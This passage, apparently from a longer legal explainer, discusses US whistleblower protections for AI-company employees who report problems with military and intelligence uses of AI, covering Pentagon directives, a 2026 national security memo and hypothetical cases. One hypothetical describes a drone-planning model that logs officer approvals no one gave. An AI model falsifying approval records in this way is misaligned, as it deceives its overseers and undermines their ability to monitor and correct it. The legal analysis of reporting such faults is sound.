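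A Google DeepMind engineer in London handed out flyers about the company's work for the Israeli government and emailed colleagues about Google's 2025 decision to drop a promise on weapons and surveillance. He has brought a legal claim in Britain, arguing that Google dismissed him and that his flyers and emails were whistleblowing. Google disputes his account, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). He would have a weak claim under the two American contractor laws, because neither lists colleagues in general among the people who can receive a protected disclosure.

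In a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, a former Google employee alleged that the company broke its own AI policies in 2024 by helping an Israeli military contractor analyze drone video, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). In July 2024, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division to help make Gemini better at identifying objects such as drones and armored vehicles. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm, according to an extract of the Post's report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. Google's principles at the time ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as The Jerusalem Post noted. The employee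 filed the complaint in August, according to International Business Times UK, apparently in 2025. The SEC has announced no finding.

The employee used a legal channel, but the contractor whistleblower laws would probably not have protected them, because the complaint did not concern an American defense contract.

### The rules a military AI project could break

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive's official text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing and requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. A defense official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*,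 that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions, which is more than the directive requires.

The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets on their own and some that need more human help. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a model that summarizes field reports. It is less clear whether the directive covers a model that recommends targets. In July 2026, an article in Just Security argued that the directive's categories may not fit new uses of AI.

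Senior Pentagon officials must review an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review when the military need is urgent, as Breaking Defense explained. An employee who suspects that officials skipped a review will find it hard to check. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An inspector general, however, can ask for the records.

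A breach of the directive might count as a violation of a "law, rule, or regulation". In *Rusin v. Department of the Treasury* (2002), the board that hears civil servants' cases read "rule" to include an agency's established standards of conduct. If that reading applies to section 4701, a skipped review could qualify, as long as it related to a defense contract. But the directive binds the department, not its suppliers, so the complaint would usually be about officials.

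On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) changed the rules for other national-security uses of AI by rescinding President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. According to EPIC, a privacy group, agencies had been following a framework, published with the Biden memo, that prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights.

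The new memo requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and bars its use for unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. It creates no channel for reporting violations, so employees must rely on the existing inspectors general and committees. It also creates no right enforceable in court, but an employee should still be able to cite it in a reprisal case because her right to complain comes from the whistleblower law. Her employer could argue that the memo's goals are too broad to count as a "rule" under that law.

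EPIC complained that the memo gives agencies little guidance on how to protect civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memo as part of the administration's shift toward more caution. EPIC's criticism matters more to a whistleblower, because she could more easily prove that an agency broke a specific ban than that a model was not "robust".

More specific rules may exist by now. The memo gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and set the same deadline for a governance policy and a classified annex. As of early December, none of the three is publicly known to have appeared. An uncleared researcher could be working on a product that breaks a rule in the annex without being allowed to read that rule. OpenAI's published contract terms cite the January 2023 version of the directive, so an engineer there should cite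 that version even if a newer one replaces it.

The law on surveillance is older and firmer. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 makes it a crime for officials to intentionally conduct electronic surveillance that no law authorizes. Executive Order 12333 also requires intelligence agencies to follow rules approved by the attorney general when they collect or keep information about Americans.

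Contract terms give whistleblowers less to rely on than they once might have. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A company that accepts this has fewer contractual limits that anyone could break, and breaking one is not necessarily a violation of law.

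Congress may turn some of these policies into law. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would bar the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch or to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS noted that the bill does not define the phrase. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong rules in the final bill.

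### How specific must a danger be?

Many faults in AI models break no rule, so an employee may have to show "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Most decisions interpreting this phrase come from civil servants' cases. Those decisions do not bind a court hearing a contractor's case, but the wording is the same, and Congress wants section 3234 enforced as much like the civil service law as possible.

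In the leading case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told The Washington Post in December 2003 that accidents had increased on a parkway near Washington, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department fired her. In 2008 the Federal Circuit said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Two years later it ruled that her statement about the parkway, which named a place, a cause and a harm that was already happening, was protected.

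A prison psychologist lost a similar argument in *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999). He had warned about his prison camp's arrangements for suicidal inmates. Suicide is as serious as a car crash, but the court found the danger too speculative because it depended on a chain of events that might never occur.

By these standards, "AI could escape human control" is not a protected disclosure, even if the employee is right. She needs to describe a particular system and how it could hurt someone. Suppose tests show that a model steering armed drones ignores an order to stop in one of every 1,000 missions, and the military plans 5,000 missions next year. If the tests reflect real conditions, she should expect about five failures. The risk on each mission is small, but a dangerous failure is likely within the year.

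A one-time risk is a harder case. Suppose a researcher estimates a 1% chance that a planned model will help someone cause an epidemic within ten years. The severity of the harm favors protection, but its distance and low probability weigh against it, and the Federal Circuit gave no formula for weighing these factors. His claim would be stronger if he reported what a model can already do, such as a test in which an existing model corrected a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. The test result would be a fact about the present, and only an attack would remain uncertain.

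In military cases, it is also unclear who counts as the "public". No known decision settles whether the term covers people in a war zone, and judges might accept a danger to American troops more readily than one to foreign civilians. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how its new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting tools from causing friendly fire. An engineer who reports a risk to civilians should also mention any risk to troops.

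Recent events can make a danger less speculative. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran. The school had been labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS did not attribute the label to an AI model, but the engineer could still cite the strike as evidence that errors in describing buildings can lead to attacks on civilians.

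### Test results hidden from the customer

Suppose the researcher at headquarters tests a model that his company is about to deliver to the Defense Department. The model keeps 96% of the warnings in English reports but only 58% in Arabic ones. His managers brief the department only on the English results.

He could report this as gross mismanagement of a defense contract or a danger to the public. It might also be a violation of law, because concealing an important fact from the government can be a crime if the company had a duty to disclose it. The AI companies' 2025 agreements, which require briefings on how their models perform, could help establish that duty. If the company lied to get paid, fraud law would give him a separate claim.

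The best person for the researcher to tell is the Defense Department official who oversees the agreement, who can ask for the missing results before anyone relies on the model. The researcher should also send those results to the department's inspector general. His evidence is probably unclassified, so he can show it to either of them without special arrangements. If the company fires him and section 4701 covers its agreement, he can seek reinstatement and eventually a jury trial.

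His complaint is most likely to fail if nobody asked about Arabic and the managers said nothing false, because a company does not have to volunteer every test it runs. The June memo gave officials until October 3 to develop standard ways to test national-security AI. If those standards include tests in other languages, he could point to a required result that the company withheld.

### A model that behaves dangerously on a classified network

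Now suppose the engineer supports a model that plans flights for unarmed surveillance drones. An officer must approve any change of route. In the classified logs, she finds that on 9 of 300 flights the model recorded an approval that no officer had given. She tells the program's managers, who keep using the model.

Because the drones are unarmed, Directive 3000.09 probably does not apply. The memo does apply, since it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and a false record of approval makes monitoring harder. Her strongest category is still danger to the public, if she can explain who might get hurt. The danger would be specific if, for example, the drones strayed into a civilian air corridor. If they only wasted fuel over an empty desert, she would not have a specific danger to report, though she might report the managers' inaction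 as mismanagement.

The employee should take the evidence to a cleared investigator in an inspector general's office. A report of mismanagement qualifies for protection more easily on an NSA contract than on an ordinary defense contract, but she can get a binding order only on the ordinary defense contract.

She may have trouble proving her case, because the logs are on a network she could lose access to the day after she complains, and she cannot lawfully take copies home. But she can use a secure channel to tell the investigator the dates of the nine flights and where the logs are, and ask the office to preserve them.

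The company could also argue that it had a correction ready and was waiting for the government approval that the memo requires. If that is true, she should direct her complaint at the officials who delayed the correction.

### A lawful use that breaks the company's policy

An AI company might promise on its website that its models will never help to choose targets. If the engineer then sees analysts lawfully use one for that purpose, neither contractor law clearly protects her for reporting it. A company's policy is not a federal law, rule or regulation, and the department may never have agreed to follow it.

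The former Google employee went to the SEC. A company can violate securities law by misleading investors about something important to them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids any employer to punish a person for reporting a possible violation to the SEC, and lets the person sue for reinstatement and double back pay. To be protected, the person must contact the SEC before the employer retaliates. An employee who has told only a manager may have to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly covers companies with publicly traded shares and gives the employee 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

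It is hard to show that investors would care. One support request from a small customer is unlikely to affect the value of a company as large as Google, but a secret targeting program that brought in a tenth of a smaller firm's income might. Companies can also change their policies. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in 2025, so an employee who saw similar work today could not accuse it of breaking that promise.

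Secrecy makes this route even harder, because the engineer cannot tell the SEC's ordinary staff how analysts use the model if that fact is classified. She could tell an inspector general, but that office investigates government programs and has little reason to enforce a company's promises to its shareholders. California's section 1102.5 might protect a report that the company had deceived consumers, but she still could not include the classified evidence.

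### Suspected unlawful surveillance

An engineer working on an NSA contract sees analysts give her company's model a list of Americans who attended a protest. They ask it to work out where each person lives and who that person knows. Nobody mentions a warrant or a foreign suspect.

This concern fits the whistleblower laws best. A violation of federal law is a protected subject under section 3234, and surveillance by an intelligence agency would probably also qualify as an "urgent concern" that can go to Congress. She can report it to the NSA's inspector general or the ICIG, and to the intelligence committees if she follows the required steps. She should not contact the people on the list, even to warn them.

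She could still be protected if she is wrong about the law, for example because a secret court order authorized the searches or the agency bought the data. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit asked what a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude from the facts the employee knew or could readily find out. A court order she had no way to see should therefore not count against her. If a supervisor showed her the order and she made the same accusation again, she would need a reason to think the searches went beyond it.

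The memo's ban on "unauthorized" surveillance could also help her, because it may cover a search that breaks the agency's internal rules but no statute. She should check which rules the analysts work under and say which one she thinks they broke.

Her remedy is much weaker than her complaint because section 3234 gives her no clear way to get her job back. An engineer who reported false bills at an Army depot could ask a jury for back pay, but one who reported illegal spying at the NSA probably could not.

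### A researcher who cannot see how the model is used

The researcher at headquarters finds that a model invents details in blurred photographs. In 14 of 100 test pictures, it describes weapons that are not there. He knows from a press release that the military has the model on its classified networks, but he has no clearance and cannot find out whether anyone there uses it on photographs. His position is much like that of the Google employees who warned that the company could not monitor its models on classified networks.

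If his company has an ordinary defense contract, he can report a danger to the public under section 4701. He can give unclassified test results to any member of Congress or to an inspector general, so he has more choice of recipients than the engineer. He could obtain the same order or jury trial as any other defense contractor's employee. If the company also works for the NSA, section 3234 may protect him too. That section covers disclosures of information that is already public, so he would not lose protection just because someone had already published the fault.

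He cannot yet show that the fault could hurt anyone. If analysts use the model only to draft emails, the 14 invented weapons are harmless. He should not press the engineer for details she is not allowed to share. He can report which version has the fault, what kind of picture triggers it and when the company delivered it. Then he can ask the inspector general to find out whether anyone uses that version to identify weapons.

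The company could reply that a danger the whistleblower can't describe is not specific. If the company had advertised the model to the military for analyzing images, he could reasonably answer by naming a likely use without knowing any secret. Without such evidence, his report might still lead an investigator to a real danger, but a judge could decide that he had only guessed.
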